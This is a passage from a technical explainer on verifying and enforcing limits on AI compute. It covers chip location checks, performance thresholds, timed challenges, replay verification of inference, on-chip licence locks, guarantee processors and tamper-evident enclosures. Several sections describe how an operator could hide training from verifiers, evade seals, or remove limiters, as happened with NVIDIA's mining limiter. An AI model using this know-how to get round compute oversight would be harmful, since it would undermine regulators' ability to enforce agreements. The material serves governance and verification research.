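The Chinese government suspects that a chip able to report its location to an American company can do other things as well. In 2025, China's cybersecurity regulator questioned NVIDIA about possible back doors in its chips. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no back doors or "kill switches" that could disable them remotely, and that both were bad ideas. According to The Decoder, software experts told Reuters that NVIDIA could build location verification without compromising the security of its chips.

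The delay method supports NVIDIA's side of this dispute because it doesn't require anyone to be able to read the chip's data or switch it off. The chip only has to sign a random number, and the delay gives the server only an upper limit on the chip's distance. With geofencing, however, an outsider who controlled the permitted area could disable the chip by changing that area.

However, Fleet Intelligence sends much more than a signed number. A foreign company might not want NVIDIA to know how busy its GPUs are, let alone share this with US officials. The company's engineers can read the program's code to see what it collects, but they can't check the chip's firmware this way and would have to trust NVIDIA about it.

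Foreign buyers' suspicion could also undermine the policy. Transformer reports the argument that they might switch to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei if American chips came with compulsory surveillance. The risk was limited in 2025 because those suppliers were still far behind, but location checks on American chips would not cover the chips of a buyer who switched.

### Who is using it

Measuring a chip's location cannot reveal whether someone in China is using it remotely. Some Chinese companies rent NVIDIA chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them. At the December hearing, Scott complained of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

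In November 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, partly to close this route. The Remote Access Security Act, another bill in Congress, would give the department explicit authority over remote use. To apply such rules, officials need to know who a cloud company's customers are and what those customers are computing.

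For example, a developer in China could train a model on chips in Johor that respond to every challenge from Singapore in 2 milliseconds, then download the finished model, and every chip would still pass its next location check.

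## How powerful a chip is and what it has computed

A location check doesn't establish the maximum performance of the chips in Johor, how much computing they have done, or what they computed. Evidence about one of these reveals little about the others, though policy proposals often conflate them. A data sheet gives a chip's maximum speed even if the chip has never been used. An electricity meter can show that a chip has been used heavily, but not what it computed.

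### The speed that export rules count

US export rules measure a chip's capability by its *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so both give about the same score. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. For each GPU in a GB300 rack, NVIDIA's specifications come to roughly:

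| Bits per operation | Trillions of operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,500 | 40,000 |
| 8 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 15,000 | 60,000 |

The GPU's TPP is therefore about 60,000, more than 12 times the main threshold of 4,800 in the October 2023 rules. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also falls under the rules if its area is small enough, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips. NVIDIA's H20 had a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold for a lower tier of controls.

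An exporter can calculate the TPP without switching the chip on, but no real program runs at the theoretical maximum. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and 2.8 million GPU-hours, so each H800 averaged:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.8 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 330 trillion operations per second

An H800 is listed at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or twice as many 8-bit ones. DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for most of the heavy work, so its chips ran at between a sixth and a third of their listed speed. GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data, so this isn't a sign of bad engineering.

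### Timed challenges

A verifier who doesn't trust a chip's data sheet, or doubts that the chip is there, can give it a task with a deadline. For example, the verifier sends a random number, and the chip uses it to generate two 100,000 by 100,000 matrices of small whole numbers and multiplies them. The usual method takes 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or about one second at an H100's listed 8-bit speed. The chip sends a hash of the result before the deadline and the result itself afterwards. The verifier can check the result with about 1/30,000 of the work, by multiplying a random list of numbers by the two original matrices in turn and checking that this gives the same answer as multiplying the list by the chip's result.

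The deadline has to allow extra time because real chips run below their listed speed. If a task would take an H100 one second at its listed speed, a reply after 1.5 seconds shows only that the owner has at least two-thirds of that speed available. This figure is approximate because some methods of multiplying matrices need fewer operations.

A memory challenge works similarly. The verifier fills an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory with random data, then sends a new random number and asks for a hash of the number and all the data. The chip can read its whole memory in about 24 milliseconds, although hashing takes longer. If the owner stored the data on another machine behind a 400 Gb/s link, fetching it would take 1.6 seconds. A correct answer within half a second therefore shows that the memory is close by.

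Both challenges set only a lower limit on the hardware an owner has. A chip with twice the memory would pass the same test, and an owner with 20,000 chips could declare 10,000 and still pass. The verifier should challenge all the declared chips at once so that one chip can't respond for two, but this wouldn't detect undeclared chips, which don't have to respond. Filling the memory could rule out a hidden program only during the test, and only if inspectors already knew how much memory the site had.

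### From electricity to operations

To estimate how much computing a site has done, a verifier can start from its energy use:

operations = energy in joules × operations per joule at full speed × share of full speed reached

Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 1.3 × 10¹⁰ joules. An A100 running at its listed speed and power does about 0.8 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, while an H100 does about 2.8 trillion 8-bit ones. The same meter reading could therefore mean:

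| Assumption | Operations per day |
|---|---|
| A100s at a third of full speed | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| A100s at full speed | 1.0 × 10²² |
| H100s at full speed, 8-bit | 3.7 × 10²² |

The highest estimate is about 11 times the lowest, before subtracting the energy used by cooling and other equipment. If inspectors know which chips the site has and which number format it uses, the main remaining unknown is the share of full speed the chips reach. Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem how to estimate the highest share achievable for a given workload and the power used at that share.

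Counters inside the chip could replace most of this guesswork. According to Ansari, the H100 already counts its operations, instructions, memory accesses and NVLink traffic, among other things. But engineers designed these counters for debugging, and the owner can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers them the weakest form of on-chip metering against cheating, but the cheapest for a domestic regulator dealing with cooperative companies. The next section covers a separate proposal for meters that resist tampering and stop the chip at a limit.

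A verifier that knows how a site trains can also use network traffic to estimate how many training steps it has run. In the earlier example with 100 billion parameters, each group of chips sends 3.2 × 10¹² bits per training step, so a verifier that measured 3.2 × 10¹⁶ bits on a group's link would estimate 10,000 steps. If the operator used DiLoCo and synchronised every 500 steps, the same traffic could mean 5 million steps.

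Classifiers combine several of these signals. The 95 per cent accuracy mentioned earlier came from classifiers trained on data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which records jobs on a university's computing cluster. The classifiers used power draw and network bandwidth for the whole cluster, and processor activity and memory bandwidth for each machine. Ansari also mentions the share of instructions that multiply and add as a sign of AI work, and reports that accuracy drops when a customer spreads training over several cloud companies. Accuracy against deliberate disguise is still largely untested, so the 95 per cent figure is weak evidence of how accurate classifiers would be under a treaty.

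### Why honest reruns differ

None of these measurements shows what the chip computed. To check that, the verifier can *replay* the declared work by rerunning a sample of it on a trusted computer and comparing the results. A recorder such as the one proposed by Cankaya and colleagues would help by fixing the inputs and outputs in advance with hashes.

Replay would be simple if it weren't for the rounding described earlier, which depends on the order in which chips add numbers. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can store only even numbers:

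(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, because 257 rounds down to 256 each time

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

GPUs usually keep more digits while they add, but the same thing happens in the later digits. Once such a difference changes one token, the rest of the answer may change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always picked its highest-ranked token.

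In a 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to *batching*. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is. The software splits up the additions differently for different batch sizes. The company rewrote the relevant routines to keep the order of addition the same for every batch size, and the model Qwen3-8B then gave identical results each time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, later adopted the same approach.

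Adding numbers in a fixed order can slow computation. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, puts the loss from Thinking Machines' routines at about 20 per cent of output. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 say their version causes very little slowdown. If others could confirm this, it would remove most of the objection to fixed orders.

### Accepting small differences

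Another option is to allow small differences between the results and set a limit on them. Karvonen and colleagues do this with the shared-seed method described earlier for catching stolen weights. When the operator's token differs from the verifier's, the verifier calculates how far the operator's token fell short, and averages this score over many tokens. The operator computes nothing extra and stores only its ordinary records.

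One test was whether the method could detect operators who secretly shrink a model's numbers to 4 bits. Operators would usually do this to save money, but under a treaty it would also free chips for secret work. The method distinguished the 4-bit models from unaltered ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits.

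Results were worse when the verifier had to accept output from several kinds of GPU as valid. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score no longer reliably detected a slight change in how randomly the model picked tokens, though giving more weight to rare, large mismatches restored much of the performance. A verifier should therefore use the same hardware and software as the operator where possible.

Comparing tokens reveals little when both sides pick the same one. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) and a second version of DiFR therefore compare the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *TOPLOC* saves the 128 largest activations in the last layer every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least, and compresses them into 258 bytes. The verifier reruns the text and rejects it if more than 38 of the 128 values have the wrong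 order of magnitude in binary, or if the rest are too far off. Honest reruns on different GPUs and software had at most 28 order-of-magnitude mismatches, while a hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67.

TOPLOC made no mistakes in these tests. It has also been used in training a model on strangers' computers. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that checking was up to 100 times as fast as generating the text, and that checking only a random sample could save more time. But Ong and colleagues warn that TOPLOC may not reliably tell 8-bit from 16-bit models, and that slight retraining of a model is much harder to detect than replacing it with a different one.

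Karvonen and colleagues point out a more serious gap, which Ong and colleagues also acknowledge. Matching activations show that the declared model could have processed the text, but not that it wrote it. An operator could have a small model write the answer, then run the declared model over it once to produce the right activations. Reading is 3 to 5 times as fast as writing, so the operator would free two-thirds to four-fifths of the declared model's time, minus whatever the small model used. Comparing tokens with a shared seed closes this gap, because the small model would often choose different tokens.

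Zero-knowledge proofs would need no tolerances, but Ong and colleagues calculate from one system's speed that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prove and another 18 days to check.

### Exact reruns and fingerprints of hardware

Cankaya argues that the verifier usually doesn't need to tolerate any differences. With ordinary serving software on NVIDIA GPUs, reruns matched to the last bit whenever five things stayed the same:

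- the model of GPU
- the exact weights
- the way the operator divides the work among GPUs
- the software versions
- the number of requests in each batch

Only the last changes from moment to moment, so the operator has to record one extra number per step. Servers that mix reading and writing in one batch would also have to record each request's length. The other customers' text made no difference, and neither did swapping one A100 for another. The exceptions were a few models that use certain 4-bit or 8-bit integer routines, in which parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

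The verifier doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates every rounding step of the GPU, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small model. For one part of the model, its results exactly matched those of four kinds of NVIDIA GPU. For another, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values in a test with 4,000 tokens.

This kind of imitation relies on research into *tensor cores*, the circuits in a GPU that multiply matrices. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, fed specially chosen numbers to 11 types of NVIDIA GPU to find out how each one rounds. They built a software model of each and compared it with real chips on up to ten million random inputs, correcting the model until the two agreed. Some of the differences they found are:

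| GPU | Products added at once, 16-bit | Fractional binary digits kept, 16-bit | Fractional binary digits kept, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | Not supported |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | Not supported |
| L40S | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| H100 | 16 | 25 | 13 |
| B200 | 16 | 25 | 25 |

Rounding can therefore help identify the hardware. A result from 16-bit arithmetic can show that an operator used an H100 rather than an A100, but the tensor cores of an H100 and a B200 round 16-bit work identically. Those two chips differ in their native 8-bit arithmetic, and the software around the tensor cores may leave other traces. The models may still contain errors, since the ten million inputs tested are a tiny fraction of those possible. One mismatch, involving extremely small numbers, was found only because a user reported it.

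Software also leaves traces in a model's internal values. Cankaya found that a major update to NVIDIA's mathematical library changed these values by 1 to 5 per cent, while a minor update did not change them. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI*, an earlier post on Cankaya's experiments, reported that nearly all of the dozens of setups tested gave exactly repeatable results when the settings stayed fixed.

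The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Added cost for the operator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DiFR, comparing tokens | None | Needs shared seeds and many tokens |
| DiFR, comparing activations | Under 1 to about 7 bytes per token | Can't show which model wrote the text |
| TOPLOC | 8 bytes and 0.26 milliseconds per token | Can't show which model wrote the text |
| Fixed order of addition | About 20% of output, or very little according to DeepSeek | Hides the batch size |
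| Exact replay | One number per step | Needs complete records of hardware and software |

Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical methods to remain necessary because real services mix GPUs and software. Their argument is convincing for a customer who buys answers from an unknown provider, but a treaty could require the operator to keep the records that exact replay needs. Even then, GPUs sometimes make silent errors, more often as they age, so an honest operator would probably occasionally fail an exact check.

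A modest sample of 3,200 checks has a 96 per cent chance of finding a false record if one in a thousand is false, as calculated earlier. Cankaya estimates that these checks would take 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, assuming 6,000 tokens per check. Three server processors could do this in a day, or about 30 if imitating the rounding takes ten times as long. Ten times as many checks, with much longer texts, would raise that to about 2,750 processors.

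The 96 per cent figure holds only if the checks are independent, but Cankaya's example takes its 3,200 requests from 50 batches of 64. If a cheat falsified one whole batch in a thousand, 50 batches would have only a 5 per cent chance of including a false one. Taking one request from each of 3,200 batches would bring the chance back to 96 per cent. This should take about the same amount of computation, since the contents of the other requests in a batch don't affect the result.

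All of this applies to inference. Training more often uses routines that add numbers in no fixed order, although DeepSeek and others have replaced them. A verifier could rerun parts of a declared training run between saved copies of the model, but Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to fool these partial reruns is another open problem.

### A hidden tenth

Suppose the operator of a site with 100,000 H100s declares that the chips only serve customers, but secretly spends a tenth of their time on training. At the speed DeepSeek reached, the secret training would use 10²⁵ operations in about 35 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses a systemic risk.

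Knowing the chips' TPP doesn't help, and neither does a timed challenge. The operator can pause the training for a second to answer.

A classifier that distinguishes training from inference would work well if the operator did not try to hide the training. Suppose it mislabels 5 per cent of both, and the verifier takes 10,000 readings across the site. An honest site running only inference would produce about 500 training alarms, while a site where a tenth of the readings came from training would produce about 1,400 (950 correct and 450 false). No single alarm would prove that training had taken place, but the total would be very hard to explain as classifier error. If the operator disguised the training well enough that the classifier flagged it no more often than inference, the total would fall back to about 500. Reinforcement learning may need little disguise, because much of its work is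 generating text, as in inference.

If the operator reported customers' answers truthfully and left out the training, replaying those answers would find nothing wrong, because the verifier can sample only what the operator has declared. But the operator also has to account for the missing tenth of the time. If it fills the gap with answers that the declared model never produced, one record in ten is false, and 44 checks have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

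The operator could instead claim that the chips were idle. An H100 draws up to 700 watts when busy and roughly 100 when idle, so if a tenth of the site's chips went idle, its power use would fall by about 6 megawatts out of 70. Checking this claim with a power meter is therefore far easier than using one to tell training from inference.

A better excuse would be that serving customers took longer than it did. The operator would need to claim that 90 hours of work took 100. A verifier could expose this only by estimating the correct time to within about 10 per cent, which is hard because GPU speed varies so much with the workload. Replay still helps, because it stops the operator from gaining more time by using a smaller or compressed model.

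Secret work can also share a batch with declared work. If an operator adds 7 undeclared requests to every batch of 64, about a tenth of the generated text is secret, and the operator could use it for reinforcement learning. The extra requests take little time, because a GPU generating text spends most of its time loading the model's weights from memory, so a check of time or power would probably miss them. Exact replay could catch them, because a batch of 71 usually rounds differently from a batch of 64. But some neighbouring batch sizes give identical results, and adding numbers in a fixed order removes the evidence completely. Cankaya therefore suggests that a treaty might require software whose results depend on batch size.

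The secret updates to the model would still have to travel between chips. A single pod of 256 GPUs working full time would need almost four years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so to finish sooner, an operator would have to use many pods and send updates between them. Taps that sample the links between pods would have a good chance of recording some of these updates, even if the operator used a method like DiLoCo, and the operator would have to disguise them as part of the declared work.

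## Limits built into the chip, and the enclosures that protect them

Replaying a sample of an operator's work can reveal forbidden computation only after the chips have done it. *On-chip enforcement* would prevent such computation by having the chip or a companion processor block any work that lacks permission. The permission is usually a licence like the one described earlier, which the chip uses up as it computes.

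With *offline licensing*, a chip can top up its allowance without an internet connection. The chip generates a random number, and its owner passes the number to the authoriser (a regulator or the manufacturer) by any route, even on a memory stick. The authoriser signs a licence that works only for that number, and the chip checks the signature before adding to its allowance. Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that the chip should stop by default when the allowance runs out, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip in a shielded building with no internet connection.

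### A ceiling on existing counters

The cheapest design would adapt the operation counters that accelerators such as the H100 already contain. A licence would set a maximum number of operations, and the firmware would slow the chip once the counter reached that number. Ansari cites a RAND proposal in which a GPU with an expired licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal speed, so 10,000 smuggled chips would do the work of 100. The proposal resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial service that lets buyers of Intel processors unlock features already on the chip.

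How long a ceiling on operations lasts depends on how fast the chip runs and how much it is used. At the speed DeepSeek reached in training, a chip performs about 8.6 × 10²⁰ operations in 30 days. If a regulator licensed that amount per chip, an owner whose chips ran three times as fast would use it up in 10 days, while an owner that left its chips idle could save it for later.

A ceiling on each chip also doesn't limit the size of a training run. A site with 100,000 such chips would have a monthly allowance of 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than eight times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The counters wouldn't show whether all of those operations went into one model.

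This design also relies entirely on firmware. Someone with physical access can sometimes make a chip accept firmware that its maker never signed, as Petrie and Aarne note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). That would remove the ceiling on one chip, but a flaw in the firmware itself could remove it on every chip of the same type.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

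Petrie's design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block works independently:

1. It starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers up.
2. It generates a 128-bit random number, which the owner passes to the authoriser.
3. It checks the returned licence against a public key wired permanently into its circuit, and increases its allowance if the signature is valid.
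4. It subtracts one from the allowance for every operation it performs, and stops at zero.

Every block also does a small part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or sending a piece of data left or right. A block that stops therefore spoils the computation.

An old licence cannot be reused because the random numbers almost never repeat. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each renewed their licences twice a day for five years, they would use about 3.7 × 10¹³ numbers. The chance that a new number matched any of them would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

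Petrie argues that with this design the attacker, rather than the defender, has to succeed every time, because the attacker has to bypass thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. If each bypass works 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of 10,000 successes in a row is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005 per cent.

Petrie mainly considers a secret private project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. It could spend up to $100,000 per chip, so it might still be able to afford an attack that takes weeks of laboratory time on each one. Petrie treats a state that openly tries to unlock its chips as a more ambitious case.

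The calculation also assumes the attacker has to defeat each block separately. A flaw in the signature circuit, or a stolen licensing key, could unlock all 10,000 blocks at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including blocks that use no cryptography.

A block of that kind would share 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each monthly licence would have to include 50 of them, which the block would pick at random. After 100 licences, an attacker who had recorded them all would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 requested. At one guess a second, trying all 2²⁵ combinations would take about a year. But some requests would be mostly for bits the attacker already knew, so a patient attacker might need less time.

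### What the half per cent leaves out

The design mentioned earlier, whose 10,000 blocks would use half a per cent of the H100's transistors, is Petrie's, and the arithmetic is correct. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 per block.

The half per cent is a share of the chip's transistors rather than its area, and the two can differ because some circuits pack transistors more densely than others. But even blocks five times as large would use only 2.5 per cent of the transistors, so the design is unlikely to fail for lack of space.

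Petrie's paper contains no measurements of speed, power or manufacturing losses. An extra circuit on a busy path could force the whole chip to run more slowly, so Petrie suggests putting the blocks where signals have time to spare. Only a detailed chip layout would show whether there are enough such places.

Manufacturing losses could matter more, because all the blocks have to work. If one block in a million failed, about 1 per cent of chips would be unusable. If one in 100,000 failed, almost 10 per cent would be. Chip makers often salvage a partly defective GPU by switching off its faulty sections, but if a chip can work without some of its blocks, an attacker has fewer to defeat.

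Someone would also have to verify that every route through the chip passes through several blocks, or software could use only the unguarded routes. Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the chip's layout and that a flaw in them could stop legitimate work. Chipmakers already manage similar risks with other circuits they add.

Renewing the licences also creates network traffic. Petrie estimates that a chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, but 10,000 numbers of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes. At that size, a site with 100,000 chips that renewed daily would send out 16 gigabytes a day, an average of 1.5 Mb/s, which exceeds the 1 Mb/s cap in the earlier example about stolen weights. This traffic is hard to police because encrypted weights look like random numbers. A thief who replaced the random numbers with encrypted weights could send out a one-terabyte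 model in about two months.

One of Petrie's variants could close this leak by replacing the random number with the block's serial number and a count of past licences. The authoriser can predict both, so they can't carry hidden data. Each block would need about 2,000 bits of write-once memory for five years of daily licences.

### A processor between the chip and everything else

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) put the enforcement in one place instead. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which a sealed enclosure holds the accelerator, its memory and a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the enclosure passes through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read.

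A limit on the size of a training run could work as follows:

1. The operator declares which accelerators will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its accelerator's partners, or asks an outside authority to approve them.
3. It sends those partners an encrypted key, so that no other device can read its accelerator's output.
4. It keeps track of how much computation went into each result and attaches a signed receipt when the result leaves.
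5. It refuses to let its accelerator combine results if their total would exceed the limit.

Unlike a simple counter, the receipts follow the computation from chip to chip, but adding them up can count the same work more than once. Suppose two chips have each done 10 units of work and exchange results. Each adds the other's receipt to its own and gets 20, which is correct. If they exchange results again, each gets 40, although they have still done only 20 units between them. After 11 exchanges, the count would be about 1,000 times too high. The 2024 report listed this problem as a research question, and Petrie and Aarne later worked through a method for counting operations across several accelerators.

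How much the guarantee processor would slow the accelerator depends on which data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating data takes about 75 operations per byte. For the H100's NVLink connections, that gives:

900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) ≈ 3 per cent

| Data that the processor encrypts | Gigabytes per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
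|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 | 11% |
| NVLink | 900 | 3% |
| The slower connection to the rest of the server | 128 | 0.5% |

These figures are rough. The 2024 report took its estimate of operations per byte from Wikipedia and the chatbot Claude, and the later estimate came from counting the steps of the encryption method. Neither estimate covers delay, but in principle most of the encryption work can happen before the data arrives, which would leave almost no delay.

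Confidential computing slowed training on eight B200s by 10 to 13 per cent in Asad and Grunseid's tests. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would normally tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent, or 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, and at most 20 per cent with high-level support. By these estimates, developers would accept a slowdown like the one on the B200s only with high-level support.

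A guarantee processor would also have to inspect the data, which NVIDIA's encryption doesn't do, but it wouldn't have to check everything. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to redo the work of one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip. If an operator had falsified 1,000 of the chip's calculations and the processor repeated a random 1 in 192 of all the calculations, it would have a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one false result. But 1/192 of a GB300's computing power is about 26 trillion 8-bit operations a second, far more than the small open-source security processors that Petrie and Aarne suggest as a starting point can perform.

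Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor in the network adapter, which outside companies could replace without redesigning the accelerator. Current adapters already encrypt up to 800 gigabits per second. But traffic between GPUs in the same rack travels over NVLink and never reaches the adapter, so the processor would have to check work inside a rack by reading the accelerator's memory. They warn that a sophisticated operator might be able to falsify the data the processor reads.

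The prototypes have not shown how fast a guarantee processor can handle an accelerator's full traffic, and no measurements of this appear to be public. The 2024 report describes a proof of concept made from ordinary components for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. Its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip's power use, which involves far less data than monitoring its traffic.

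Ansari prefers the guarantee processor for international agreements because an enclosure can protect it more easily than blocks scattered across a chip, although the processor creates a single point of failure.

### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA's limit on its gaming cards shows what can happen when millions of owners have a reason to remove a limit. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could hardly find any. That February, NVIDIA released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half, without slowing games or other programs. The company said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

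The limit had been in place for less than three weeks when, in March, NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver that removed it on some cards. The company withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. New versions of several cards followed in May with a revised limiter. By August 2021, mining software had restored those cards to about 70 per cent of full speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that it had reached 100 per cent. Ethereum abandoned mining four months later, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

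The first failure was NVIDIA's own mistake, and a similar mistake could defeat any design in which the maker's signature can override the limit. The case also shows that owners will work hard to remove a limit that costs them money every day.

NVIDIA's mining limiter is weaker evidence about licences. The limiter estimated from a program's behaviour whether it was mining, whereas a licence check works the same way whatever the chip computes. NVIDIA was also trying to steer cards towards gamers, and a limit that partly held for a year may have been good enough for that, but it would not be good enough for an arms-control agreement.

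### Seals, meshes and security modules

A *tamper-evident* device shows that someone has interfered with it, while a *tamper-resistant* device makes interference difficult. Some devices are also *tamper-responsive*, meaning they react to an intrusion, for example by erasing their keys.

Seals are the simplest form of tamper evidence. In the 1990s, Roger Johnston and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory examined 94 kinds of seal, many of them in wide use. They found quick, cheap, low-tech ways to defeat every one, and a seal's price was a poor guide to its security. They thought small changes to the seals, or to how people used them, could improve many of them considerably.

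A weak seal may still be useful on a large site. Petrie and Aarne accept that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but they doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed. At five minutes per seal, one person would need more than 800 hours to defeat 10,000, and data centres typically have cameras running constantly. This argument doesn't apply to rules that someone can break by altering only a few devices.

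A sensing mesh is harder to get past. The maker embeds a fine, winding conductor in the wall of the enclosure, and a sensor continuously measures its resistance or capacitance, which change if someone cuts or drills through the conductor. A battery keeps the sensor running when the power is off. Other sensors can detect unusual temperatures, voltages, radiation or laser light. Another method measures how radio waves travel inside the enclosure, but one prototype was tested only with metal probes.

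The mesh can also supply an encryption key. Tiny differences in manufacturing give every mesh its own electrical properties, which a circuit can turn into a secret number. This is called a physically unclonable function. If the chip's firmware is encrypted with that number, damage to the mesh makes the firmware unreadable. This method needs no battery, but measuring the mesh can take seconds, while an active sensor reacts within about a millisecond. Petrie and Aarne add that an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from an employee of the chip maker, might be able to use it on every chip.

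Banks and governments already rely on *hardware security modules*, hardened devices that store keys and sign messages without revealing the keys. The US and Canadian governments certify them under a standard called FIPS 140-3, whose four levels set roughly these physical requirements:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial-quality components |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of opening |
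| 3 | A strong case, and erasure of secrets if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of penetration anywhere in the casing, and protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures |

Only four devices on sale in April 2025 had the top rating, according to Petrie and Aarne. IBM and Private Machines made them. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

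A certificate shows that a laboratory checked a device against the requirements, but not how long a team with a given budget would need to break into the device. The modules also usually protect their owner's secrets from other people, whereas an enclosure under a treaty would have to keep the owner out.

### Enclosures for AI servers

An AI accelerator gives off far more heat than a security module, and the heat has to get out through the enclosure. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues calculated what would happen if a wall of solid copper 2 centimetres thick carried away the 700 watts from an H100-sized chip with an area of 820 square millimetres:

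temperature difference = (700 ÷ 0.00082) × 0.02 ÷ 401 ≈ 43°C

The 401 is copper's thermal conductivity. With the outside of the wall at 20°C, the chip would reach about 63°C, which is acceptable. With coolant at 40°C, it would reach about 83°C. The calculation leaves out the joints between the layers, which also resist heat flow, and a real wall would also have to contain a sensing mesh.

The enclosure could instead surround both the chip and its cooling plate, with pipes passing through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest circulating the liquid in a closed loop inside the enclosure and passing its heat to a second loop outside. For air-cooled machines, they suggest walls of metal foam that let air through but leave no straight path for a tool. They mention no test of either design with a working accelerator.

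Repairs are another difficulty, because every opening gives the owner a chance to interfere. How often this happens depends mostly on how many GPUs share an enclosure. O’Gara and colleagues assume that accelerators last about three years. If operators replace 0.45 per cent of GPUs a year, as in the study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the chance of at least one replacement in that time is:

| GPUs in the enclosure | Chance of a replacement in three years |
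|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 4 (one tray) | 5% |
| 72 (one rack) | 62% |

One remedy is to put spare GPUs inside the enclosure and never open it. At the same failure rate, three spares would be enough for about 98 per cent of racks, if the failures were independent. Petrie and Aarne think this approach would suit NVIDIA's racks better than Google's pods, where a single failed chip disrupts the routes between the others. But cables, memory and pumps also fail, so the table understates how often someone would want to open the enclosure.

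Smaller enclosures make repairs easier because technicians can replace the whole sealed unit. They also limit an attacker who gets into one to a single GPU. Larger enclosures are quicker to develop because they don't have to fit closely around each type of chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that the connections between protected parts can also be vulnerable. An attacker might be able to take a system apart and reassemble it without breaching any chip.

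For enforcement, the enclosure would also have to disable the accelerator when it detected a break-in. Designs for this include blowing tiny fuses throughout the chip, sending a surge of voltage through it, or burning it with a reactive material. False alarms would be expensive. If each GPU had its own enclosure and one enclosure in 1,000 raised a false alarm each year, a site with 100,000 GPUs would lose 100 working GPUs a year.

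Several groups want such enclosures or say they are building them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out how to protect model weights from the most capable states, calls for shielded racks and requires accelerators that protect a model even under physical attack. The shielding keeps radio signals in and would not by itself reveal that someone had opened the rack. In a job advertisement for TamperSec, jonathan h wrote that the company's enclosures prevent even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. At the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025), a talk on protecting AI accelerators and similar hardware included a design described as ready for immediate use. No independent attack on either design appears to have been published.

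### The case against a remote off-switch

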